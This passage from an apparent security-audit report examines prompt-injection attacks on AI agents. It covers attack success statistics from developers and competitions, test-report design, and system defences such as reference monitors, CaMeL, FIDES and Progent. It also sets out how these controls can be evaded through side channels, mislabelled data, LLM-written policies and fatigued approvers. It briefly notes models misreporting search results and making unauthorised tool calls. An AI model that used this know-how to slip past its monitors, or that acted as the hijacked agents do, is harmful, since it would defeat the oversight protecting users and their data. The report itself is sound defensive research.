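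The 95% success rate does not estimate the chance that an ordinary criminal gets through. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what it would cost. They also tested each defence alone, whereas a product may combine several. They followed each defence's original test procedure, so the rates cannot be used to rank the twelve defences. The study does show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is poor evidence that a defence will resist new ones. The same was true in image recognition about a decade earlier, when simple variants of known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

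### Public competitions

Competitions bring in more attackers than any supplier employs. For the benchmark behind the Opus 4.5 chart, Gray Swan collected attacks from an online arena where thousands of people tried to break current models, and kept the attacks that worked on several models. By mid-2026, Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark because it no longer distinguished between models.

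A later Gray Swan competition focused on indirect injection. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models from leading developers and found at least one successful attack on every model. The number of successes differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

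The organisers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten a robust model often worked on weaker ones, but attacks on weak models seldom worked on robust ones. An auditor can therefore use a collection of attacks that beat the most resistant models as a quick first test for any other system. A system's resistance to attacks written for weak models is very little evidence that it is secure.

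Even so, the 250,000 attempts are only a sample of the attacks that several hundred people thought of within the rules of one contest. Whether at least one attack succeeds also depends on how long the contest runs, so that result cannot be used as a success rate.

### What developers report in 2026

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports prompt injection results for coding, computer use (where the agent operates programs through the screen) and browsing. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. The table shows the results for the model with extended thinking and without extra safeguards. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how many scenarios would have had at least one successful attempt if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

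| Setting | Attempts | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% | 13 | 27 |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% | 1 | 9 |
| Browsing | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 11 | 41 |

The 0.54% attack success rate in computer use comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. Fourteen scenarios are also too few to give a precise estimate of the share that can be broken. Even if they were a random sample of what users do, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 0.2% to 34%.

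Opus 5 resisted prompt injection much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In coding, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56%. But the attacker was an automated tool from Gray Swan that had trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

Anthropic also tested the model with safeguards. In the browser, these are a detector that inspects what tools return and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, which the company together calls auto mode. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.23% per attempt. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed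 or fail together. Counting each scenario as one trial gives an upper bound of 2.3% of scenarios, for attackers with ten attempts. With auto mode on, the earlier Opus 4.8 was successfully attacked in only one scenario out of 129, and the difference between one and zero could easily be chance.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in computer use with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario, and said it would develop stronger attacks. In the July 2026 card, attacks on the later model Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7 of 14 computer-use scenarios. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the change comes from a better attacker and how much from a different model.

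To compare different companies' models, the card uses a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan built from the indirect-injection competition. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark (the most resistant model from another company) and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have added safeguards, so the comparison does not obviously favour Claude. However, the attacks are a fixed set, and nobody wrote them to target Opus 5.

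OpenAI's own results rank its models in opposite orders on two measures of resistance to prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI also reported that direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. A supplier that quoted only this last figure for a Sol-based assistant that reads strangers' mail would leave out indirect attacks, which are the more relevant risk.

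Moving an attack to a different entry point can change which of two models appears more resistant. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo with the same injected text, placed either in a tool's results or in its description. The order of the two models reversed in 35 of the 78 pairs (44.9%), whereas two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half. Attack success against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.8% in tool results to 74.6% in descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 it fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Most models showed smaller differences. Testing only tool results understated a model's higher attack success rate by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4, so a few models account for most of the gap. Two defences, spotlighting and repeating the user's request, also worked much better against attacks through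 tool results than against attacks through descriptions.

### What a sound test report contains

An auditor who receives a single percentage should ask for the rest of the report. The previous section's invented claim for the office assistant included the threshold that an attacker with ten attempts per document falsifies a material point in the summaries of at most 5% of the test documents. A report that supports this claim might contain the following, again with invented figures.

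| Element | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| System | Release 4.2, with the same hashes as in the claim and all safeguards as customers receive them |
| Attackers | Four specialists who have read the design, and an automated attacker that trained against this release |
| Budget | Ten attempts per document, after 20 working days of preparation on a copy of the system |
| Held-out scenarios | 60 documents for practice and 124 others for the result, none of which the supplier used to train or adjust the system |
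| Results per scenario | The outcome of all ten attempts on each document, with logs, and separate totals for mail, shared files, pasted text and notes in memory |
| Success rate | The attackers falsified a material point in 2 of 124 documents (1.6%), with a 95% upper bound of 5.0% |
| Utility | The assistant completed 92% of ordinary tasks without an attack and 90% under attack |

To show with 95% confidence that the attack success rate for similar documents is at most 5%, the testers need 59 documents if attacks succeed on none of them, 93 if they succeed on one and 124 if they succeed on two. The testers count documents rather than attempts because repeated attempts on the same document are not independent. If the supplier wants to make the claim separately for mail, shared files, pasted text and memory, it needs at least 59 documents for each. The testers also have to fix the number in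 advance, since otherwise the supplier could keep adding documents until the upper bound fell to 5%.

Testers who call their attacks "adaptive" should describe what the attackers knew and when they could change their attacks. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see inside the model, those who see the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs, and those who see only the output. An attacker may be able to subscribe to the office assistant and practise on it, so the testers should have at least that much access. The budget should include preparation as well as final attempts, because an attacker can practise on a copy for a month and then send the victim a single email.

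Held-out scenarios guard against two errors. If the attackers practise on the scenarios used in the test, the measured attack success rate may be too high for a target they have not seen. If the supplier trained or adjusted the system on those scenarios, the rate will probably be too low. Anthropic says its models never saw the 129 browser environments in training. An outside auditor can get more assurance by writing some of the scenarios and keeping them from the supplier until the test.

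The share of successful attempts and the number of broken scenarios can move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's coding test, the detector reduced the share of successful attempts against another model, Claude Mythos 5, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Success rates also depend on the denominator. For the browser test of Opus 4.5, the company divided the successes by the number of attacks the model encountered, not the number planted. Excluding attacks on pages the agent never opened is reasonable, but it makes the rate hard to compare with one from a different test.

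Ordinary tasks have to be tested with the same settings as the attacks. In the AgentDojo study, a detector of injected text raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Training can also have side effects that a count of completed tasks may miss. Before releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found two cases in which early versions of the model left out or misreported information from simulated searches. Anthropic thinks the cause was its training against prompt injection, which teaches the model to ignore suspicious material. An office assistant with this problem could leave a genuine email out of a summary because it looked suspicious, without telling the user.

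### Where testing is enough

Testing is good at finding flaws. A successful attack gives the supplier a specific fault to repair, and a tester can stumble on a fault that a careful reader of the design would miss. Tests can also expose faults in other tests. For example, CAISI repaired several errors in AgentDojo's scenarios before its hijacking study.

Rerunning the same set of attacks also catches changes that make a system worse. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, although the two were about equally resistant in coding. A company that switched its browser agent from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5 without rerunning the test would not notice that it now depended almost entirely on the safeguards. Old attacks are enough for this purpose, because a system has certainly got worse if attacks it used to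 resist start to succeed.

Rankings are useful when the differences are large and the test resembles the buyer's own use. If the same indirect attacks succeed 2% of the time against one model and 20% against another, a buyer can reasonably prefer the first. Differences of a fraction of a percentage point mean little. Anthropic describes a change from 0.39% to 0.43% in the computer-use test as noise, since it came from one additional successful attack in 2,800 attempts.

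For some products, a low and falling attack success rate may be all the evidence a buyer needs. For example, if an assistant sorts newsletters into folders and cannot send or delete anything, a successful injection puts a newsletter in the wrong folder, and the employee moves it back. The expected loss is the number of attacks times the success rate times the loss per success, and here the loss per success is close to zero. Proving that no injection can ever misfile a newsletter would cost more than the misfiled newsletters do. People accept occasional mistakes from spam filters for the same reason.

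One can argue that attack tests exaggerate the danger. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, suggests that few people are yet trying hard to write effective injections, though he considers this weak protection.

Evidence is mixed on whether an attacker's ignorance of the target system protects it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that guessing the model's name wrong halved their attack's success rate, but an attacker can avoid guessing, and knowing the correct names of the model and user raised the rate by only 1.9 percentage points. CAISI's attacks also worked in settings they weren't written for. Detection is less likely when the attempts are spread across different victims. Anthropic notes that one hostile text on a public web page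 can reach every agent that reads the page. If 100,000 assistants read it and 0.2% follow its instructions, the attacker succeeds 200 times, and no user has seen more than one attempt.

Two hundred failures are a nuisance if they only misfile newsletters, but they do serious harm if they send payments to a thief or leak confidential files, because a bank cannot reverse all the payments and a leaked file cannot be taken back. Where such harm is possible, Willison advises designing the application on the assumption that a sufficiently motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

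## How system design can limit what injected instructions do

A designer who takes that advice treats the model as a component that an attacker may control at any moment, and uses ordinary software to control which of its requests take effect. The model in the office assistant may still generate a request to forward a contract to a stranger, but whether the email is sent depends on code that the stranger's text cannot change.

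### The reference monitor and least privilege

The idea is about fifty years old. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every access to protected data or functions against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues use his three conditions as a checklist for agents:

- The system invokes the monitor on every access, so nothing can go around it.
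- Nobody whom the monitor is supposed to restrain can alter it.
- It is small enough for someone to verify that it works.

In the office assistant, the monitor would sit between the harness and the tools. The first condition fails if any route to the outside bypasses the monitor, as one did in EchoLeak. The second fails if the assistant can edit the file that contains the policy. The third fails if the monitor is itself an LLM, because nobody can verify how an LLM will respond to every possible input.

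The monitor also needs a good policy. Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, each program gets only the access that its task requires. To find out whether the printer supplier has replied, the assistant needs to search the mail but not send any. Agents seldom work this way. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent has one identity with access to every tool and all the data, so an attacker who takes control of the agent gains all of that access. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), providers advise users to switch tools on only as they need them, which is a manual form of least privilege.

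A monitor stops more attacks when its rules distinguish more finely between tool calls. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built four monitors and checked which of 33 working attack variants each would let through. The monitor that used a list of permitted tools let through 27. Simple checks on the arguments of each call reduced this to 18. An attacker can get past these checks by, for example, adding a second address to a list of recipients or writing a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. Checks hardened against such tricks let through 6. The strictest monitor, which tied each permission to the task at hand and stopped confidential data from leaving, let through one.

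### CaMeL, step by step

A rule about tools and arguments does not cover where an argument came from. If the employee's task involves sending mail, the attacker may be able to supply the address. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which tracks where arguments come from. CaMeL builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this pattern keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's input.

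Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to find the amount due on the printer supplier's invoice and mail it to Priya in accounts. One of the mails about the invoice contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. In simplified form, CaMeL would proceed like this:

1. The planner, an LLM, receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program:

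```
mails  = search_mail("printer invoice")
amount = ask_reader("What amount is due?", mails, type=number)
send_mail(to=directory("Priya"), text=amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It carries out the search and stores the result under the name `mails`, together with a record of where the data came from and who may read them. The planner does not see the text.
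3. A second LLM, the quarantined model, receives the mails and the question about the amount. It also reads the hidden line and may well obey it, but it has no tools. All it can do is return an answer, and the interpreter accepts only a number.
4. The interpreter records that `amount` derives from the mails, so any restriction on the mails now applies to the amount.
5. Before it runs the last line, the interpreter checks the company's policy. Suppose the policy requires that the recipient's address come from the employee or the company directory, and that the recipient be allowed to read the data. Priya meets both requirements, and the mail goes out.

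The contract stays where it is because no line of the program fetches it, and the attacker's text arrived too late to add one. The record of where each piece of data came from matters when the program has to use something from the mail. If the employee had asked the assistant to send a confirmation to the address on the invoice, the program would have taken that address from untrusted text. The policy check would then have blocked the call or asked the employee about it. The separation between the two models would not have caught the problem.

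The attacker can still make the quarantined model return 9,000 when the invoice shows 900, and Priya would receive the wrong figure in a permitted email.

The planner also cannot write a program for a task whose steps depend on the content of the mail, such as "do whatever my manager asks for in her last message". In these cases, CaMeL asks the user to approve the action. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem in this area, because an attacker can deceive the user, who also soon tires of approving actions.

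### Labels in FIDES and rules in Progent

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time, and attaches two labels to every message and value. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the system combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value was, and only people allowed to read both values may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

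FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. It allows a consequential call only if trusted data alone led to it, and it allows data in an email or chat message only if every recipient is permitted to read it. With only the second check, which protects confidentiality, an injected instruction could still trigger an email, but that email could disclose data only to people permitted to read it.

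The integrity check would soon bring an ordinary agent's work to a halt, because once the model has read one stranger's email, the whole conversation is untrusted and no consequential call can follow. FIDES therefore puts an untrusted value into a variable and shows the model only the variable's name when showing the value would lower the conversation's label. The model can still read trusted data directly, unlike in a system that hides every result.

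This arrangement allows some tasks whose next step depends on a stranger's text. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to check the last three mails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planner has a quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads only that single bit. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model fill in a calendar entry that the planner never sees. An attacker can produce a false appointment but cannot give the planner a new instruction. The policy has to make an exception for the untrusted bit, the kind of exception that Garby and colleagues criticise. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answer types out of the version they evaluated, so their results do not test them.

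Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call before it runs, without changing how the agent plans. Its policy is a list of rules such as "allow a Slack message when the recipient is alice". Progent blocks any call that no rule permits and sends the agent an error message so it can try something else.

An LLM writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything from outside, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, then compares the old rules with the new ones. If the new rules permit nothing that the old ones forbade, Progent adopts them automatically. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can shrink automatically but can grow only with approval.

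In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules permit only a search for that email. The list contains instructions to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the LLM proposes rules for three more tools, and the approver accepts them. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the LLM follows it and proposes a rule that permits sending email, the solver detects that the rule would expand the agent's permissions, and the approver can reject it.

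### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are complete systems. A supplier can also apply the same idea in a simpler form. In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues catalogued six design patterns for agents, all of which restrict what the agent can do once it has taken in untrusted text:

- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
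- Plan, then execute: the model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside content.
- Map-reduce: a separate model call processes each document and returns only a restricted result, so that a hostile document cannot influence how the others are handled.
- Dual LLM: one model plans, and another reads untrusted text without tools.
- Code, then execute: the model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL.
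- Context minimisation: the system removes text from the model's input once it has served its purpose. For example, it can drop the user's question after turning it into a database query.

Under Meta's even simpler "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities within one session: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. The supplier of the office assistant, which has all three, could comply by switching off outgoing mail whenever a session includes mail from strangers. The rule is easy to apply when choosing features, but it is coarse. An agent that reads web pages and can delete public posts but has no private data satisfies the rule, yet an injection could still make it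 delete the posts.

| Design | What holds if the trusted base works | What the trusted base contains |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted content cannot add steps to the plan, and each value reaches a tool only if the policy accepts its origin and readers | The user's request, the interpreter, the labels, the policies and the tools' code |
| FIDES | Untrusted content cannot trigger a consequential call, and labelled data goes only to permitted readers | The user's messages, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the labels, the policies and the planner's code |
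| Progent | Every call matches a rule, and the rules do not widen without approval | The first set of rules, the checking code and solver, the approver and the tools' code |
| Six design patterns | Depends on the pattern; at best, untrusted content cannot trigger a consequential action | The code that fixes the plan or the list of actions, and the decision about which content to trust |
| Rule of Two | An attacker lacks one of the abilities needed to steal data | The settings that keep that ability switched off, or the human reviewer |

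The quarantined model does not appear in the table because CaMeL and FIDES assume that an attacker may control it completely.

### Results and costs

The most widely used test is again AgentDojo.

| Design and agent model | Successful attacks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, o3 | None within its threat model | 77%, against 84% undefended |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 0, against 152 undefended | 50%, against 84% undefended |
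| Progent, GPT-4o | 1.0%, against 39.9% undefended | About the same as undefended |

Narisetty and colleagues report the CaMeL figures as results under attack, while Aljumaily and colleagues cite them without mentioning an attack. The FIDES percentages are averages of the rates Costa and colleagues published for the four settings without an attack. The rows cannot be used to rank the designs because the models and procedures differ.

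CaMeL also uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, which roughly triples the running cost if the supplier pays by the token.

FIDES fails more tasks, partly by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity check forbids. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the conversation's label. With the stronger model o1, FIDES solved 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o, so part of the loss should shrink as models improve. An ordinary agent under the same kind of policy, but without the variables, solved only about 42% of tasks on average.

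AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES. Costa and colleagues reclassified them by hand, bringing the count to zero, because the system had blocked the call, the policy allowed it, or only text had changed. They also labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This labelling is a reasonable way to test whether enforcement works when the labels are correct. But a company can't know which fields future attacks will use, so the zero is not evidence that the company would label its data correctly.

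Shi and colleagues set Progent to accept every widening of the rules, as a careless user might. This is a worst case, as they say, but it also means that the 1.0% does not measure monotonic confinement. With this setting, the solver's check restricts nothing, and security depends on the LLM proposing sensible rules. The LLM's first set of rules alone, without any updates, reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that push the agent towards a particular hotel, because they do not claim that Progent stops an attacker who only influences a choice among permitted options.

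On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. Rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand reduced the rate to zero.

AgentDojo's tasks are fairly simple. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, re-evaluates Progent and CaMeL on harder, open-ended tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, the designs had trouble assigning suitable policies and blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL's 77% on AgentDojo is therefore a poor guide to how much of an employee's real work it would complete.

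A monitor can also help a model complete harmless tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues ran two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 13 tasks. Without a defence, the smaller one completed 50% of the harmless tasks and often made unauthorised calls that no attacker had asked for. Their strictest monitor blocked those calls, and the model then completed 71%.

### Do the designs hold against attackers who adapt?

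Designs that enforce limits outside the model have been tested against adaptive attacks much less than the defences inside the model that Nasr and colleagues broke. Narisetty and colleagues found no standardised, independent evaluation across these systems with attackers who know the defence, and ran a small one themselves.

They attacked Progent on AgentDojo, using Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and as the LLM that writes the rules. To try to get the LLM to add a rule permitting the harmful action, their adaptive attack presented the action as a routine step the user had already authorised. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three settings and ran the study three times.

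| Setting | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The model ignored the injected text in the office tasks even without a defence, so those results lower every mean but provide no evidence about Progent. Excluding them, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Three nearly identical runs show that the result is repeatable for these tasks and this model, but they do not increase the number of tasks sampled.

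The adaptive attack may have done worse than the standard one because it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite wording, meant for the LLM writing the rules, also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. Like Shi and colleagues, they let that LLM widen the rules, so they mainly tested whether an attack could get one small model to write a bad rule. They did not try attacks optimised with access to the model's internal values or attacks that use only tools already permitted, and they name both as next steps. Their report has not been peer-reviewed, and their company develops security tools for agents based on the same principle.

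With this model, the Progent defence also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the share of tasks solved under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

Shi and colleagues had attacked their own system with a conditional instruction aimed at the policy update, a request to permit the tools needed for the attack, and an automated tool that searches for successful injections. All three raised attack success only slightly. Together, the two studies are encouraging about Progent, but neither used attacks as strong as those Nasr and colleagues used against the twelve defences inside the model.

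Aljumaily and colleagues tested only fixed attacks on real models, but their results show why a success rate alone is a poor way to judge a monitor. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the agent requested the attacker's action in 84% of 156 attacks. The strictest monitor let 7.7% succeed, while marking outside text and adding a detector, an LLM that looks for injections, let none succeed. All 12 of the monitor's failures came from a single task, in which the attacker had the agent write a false statement about a pressure reading into a report it was allowed to write. The designers had predicted this weakness from the monitor's rules, but nobody can list the texts that would fool the detector. A buyer who compared only success rates would miss this difference and choose the detector.

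### How the guarantees fail

A guarantee about design is conditional on its trusted base, and each part of that base can fail.

#### Wrong labels

CaMeL and FIDES can only enforce the labels they are given. Costa and colleagues infer who may read a mail from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. If the system treats mail from colleagues as trusted, an attacker who hacks one colleague's account can send text that the system trusts. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so if a programmer forgets to label a new tool's results, the system trusts them without any warning. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted is safer, but it makes the system somewhat less useful until somebody labels the data.

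Suppliers may also relax labels deliberately. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to "trusted" after an injection detector finds no injection in it. The integrity guarantee for that document is then only as strong as the detector, even though the rest of the system is deterministic.

#### Loose policies

The protection a monitor provides depends on its rules. For example, a rule that lets the office assistant send mail only to addresses in the company's contact list stops very little if outsiders can add themselves to the list by replying to a mail. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model while removing rules at random from their strictest monitor, and scored the harm of the worst action in each run from 0 to 10. The average score was 0.69 with all the rules in place, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 at 60%.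 The scores depend on the researchers' own severity ratings, so the rise in harm is more informative than the exact values.

#### Side channels

Labels follow data from one value to the next, but information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. Suppose a program sends the supplier a standard reminder only if a confidential contract contains a penalty clause. The reminder's text contains nothing secret, but the supplier learns about the clause by receiving it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated two working leaks of this kind against CaMeL, one through actions that depended on secret data and one through errors that an attacker can trigger.

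Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES provides only explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the choice and order of tool calls. They consider full non-interference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after a call that may read secrets. For an office assistant, leaking one bit at a time is probably tolerable when the secret is a long contract, but less so when the secret is whether the company will accept a bid, which a single bit can reveal.

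#### A model that writes the policy

When an LLM writes the rules, an attacker can target the LLM. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates still depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions in tool results, so an update could relax the rules by mistake. The solver's check answers this objection if someone reviews the updates that loosen the rules or the system refuses them all. However, refusing them all would leave the agent in Shi and colleagues' example able to find Alice's to-do list but unable to carry it out.

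The first set of rules is safer because the LLM writes it before any outside text arrives, but it can still allow too much when the user's request is vague. The solver compares new rules with old ones, so it cannot detect that the first set allowed too much.

#### Users who approve everything

All these designs rely on a person to decide cases that the rules do not settle. With manual approval, attack success against Progent fell to zero on AgentDojo. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never grant unrestricted use of the payment tool. Only 6% of the policy updates needed approval, which would help keep a real reviewer attentive.

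Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a less ideal reviewer, who at first catches 90% of harmful requests and gets worse with fatigue and repetition. When approval was the only defence, a compromised model that kept submitting requests got a severe action through in every run. Even a reviewer who never tired let one through in 92.6% of runs, because a 10% chance of missing each harmful request makes at least one mistake likely over many requests. Automatic refusal after the first request in a run cut the figure to 17.3%. When the strictest monitor backed up the reviewer, no severe action succeeded, whatever the reviewer did. The study modelled reviewers with equations, but repeated requests also give human reviewers more chances to make a mistake.

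### Use in products

Developers can add such controls to existing agents. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two popular toolkits for building agents, and to OpenHands, a finished agent product. Attack success fell to around 1% in their tests. For OpenHands, they used a proxy, a program that the agent's traffic passes through, and left the agent's code unchanged. A proxy cannot check tools built into the agent, so it meets the first condition for a reference monitor only if the agent has no such tools. CaMeL and FIDES require more work from a supplier, who has to rewrite the agent or adopt a new planner.

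It is unclear how many commercial products work this way in late 2026. At the end of 2025, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* still described the typical agent as one with access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. Some of the best-documented product defences are in the right place but do not meet all the conditions. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, for example, checks tool calls as a reference monitor would, but nobody can verify it as they could a short list of rules. Microsoft's option to keep outside messages out of Copilot's sources is closer to the Rule of Two, because it removes one of the abilities an attacker needs.

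Agents that operate a browser or a whole computer are the hardest to bring under such rules. A call to a mail tool specifies the recipient, which a monitor can check against a list. A click specifies only a position on the screen, and whether it opens a menu or confirms a payment depends on what is displayed at that moment. Shi and colleagues exclude such agents from Progent's present scope and suggest that a future policy might permit clicks only within the region of an approved application. That would keep the agent out of an unapproved banking program, but it would not distinguish between the buttons for sending and discarding a message in an approved mail program, which may be a few pixels apart.

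## How an auditor can check a claim about design

The supplier of the office assistant might show an auditor a diagram in which every tool call passes through a monitor, but the running system may differ. A developer may have added a tool that bypasses the monitor, or the supplier may have installed the monitor without switching it on. To check for such differences, an auditor can read the design and the code, analyse the policy, and run a copy of the system with parts replaced or removed.

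### Listing every path

In a design review, the auditor lists every place where an outsider's text can enter the system and every operation that can disclose or change something. The auditor then traces the routes from those entry points to those operations and checks that each route goes through the monitor. This requires the source code, the prompts, the tool definitions and the permission settings, and usually some of the developers' time.

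Rules that exist only in a prompt do not count as controls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents, which found that between 84% and 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. If the office assistant's system prompt forbids sending the salary file outside, the auditor looks for code that enforces the rule. Without such code, the rule supports only a tendency claim.

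*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work. Its program builds a graph whose nodes are the agent's components and whose arrows show calls and data flows. It marks known weaknesses on the nodes, records built-in safeguards as conditions, and searches for paths from an entry point to a sensitive operation. In Aider, a programming agent, one model plans changes and passes them to another that edits the code. The graph showed that a single setting in the call between them switched off the check on the first model's output. An auditor relying on a diagram that included this check would have wrongly concluded that it ran, even though it was in the code.

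Lv and colleagues then tried an attack along each path. They found 70 paths in five open-source programming agents, and 44 of the attacks caused a violation. The other 26 paths may be harmless, or the attacks along them may have been too weak.

A complete list of paths, all of which pass through the monitor, strongly supports a non-interference claim, but it is hard to know that the list is complete. *When Agents Do Not Stop* mentions AgentProof, which verifies structural properties of an agent's workflow graph. An auditor could use such a tool to check that no path in the graph bypasses the monitor, but it would not detect paths missing from the graph. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* traces 221 real vulnerabilities to 15 root causes in seven components, so a reviewer who looks only at the prompts and the monitor will miss many of the places where flaws occur.

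### Comparing the diagram with the actual permissions

For the next check, the auditor needs to see the assistant's credentials, its cloud account settings and the firewall rules, and to run commands on the machine that hosts the harness. From that machine, they try to connect directly to an outside server. They also try to send an email with the assistant's credential without going through the monitor. If either attempt works, the diagram is missing a route.

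Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a monitor of this kind, a gateway between an agent and its tools that refuses any call that no policy permits. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the policy applies to all tool traffic routed through the gateway. If a developer connects a tool directly to the agent, calls to that tool bypass the gateway. AWS also lets customers test a policy against logs before they enable it in production, so an auditor who finds a policy still has to check that it actually blocks calls.

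The auditor also looks for permissions that the assistant does not need. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* cites specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise that an agent should not be able to open a record that the person it acts for cannot open through the normal application. An assistant that serves one employee but holds a credential for every mailbox in the company fails this check, however well its monitor works.

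Software can do part of the checking. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that reads configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It flags access to too many folders, servers that require no login, and passwords left in files. It can also detect changes from an earlier configuration.

Reviewing permissions shows the most that a compromised assistant could reach, but not whether the assistant uses a necessary permission properly. An assistant that writes to suppliers needs a credential for outside mail, and the same credential would let it send them a confidential contract.

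### Tracing data through the code

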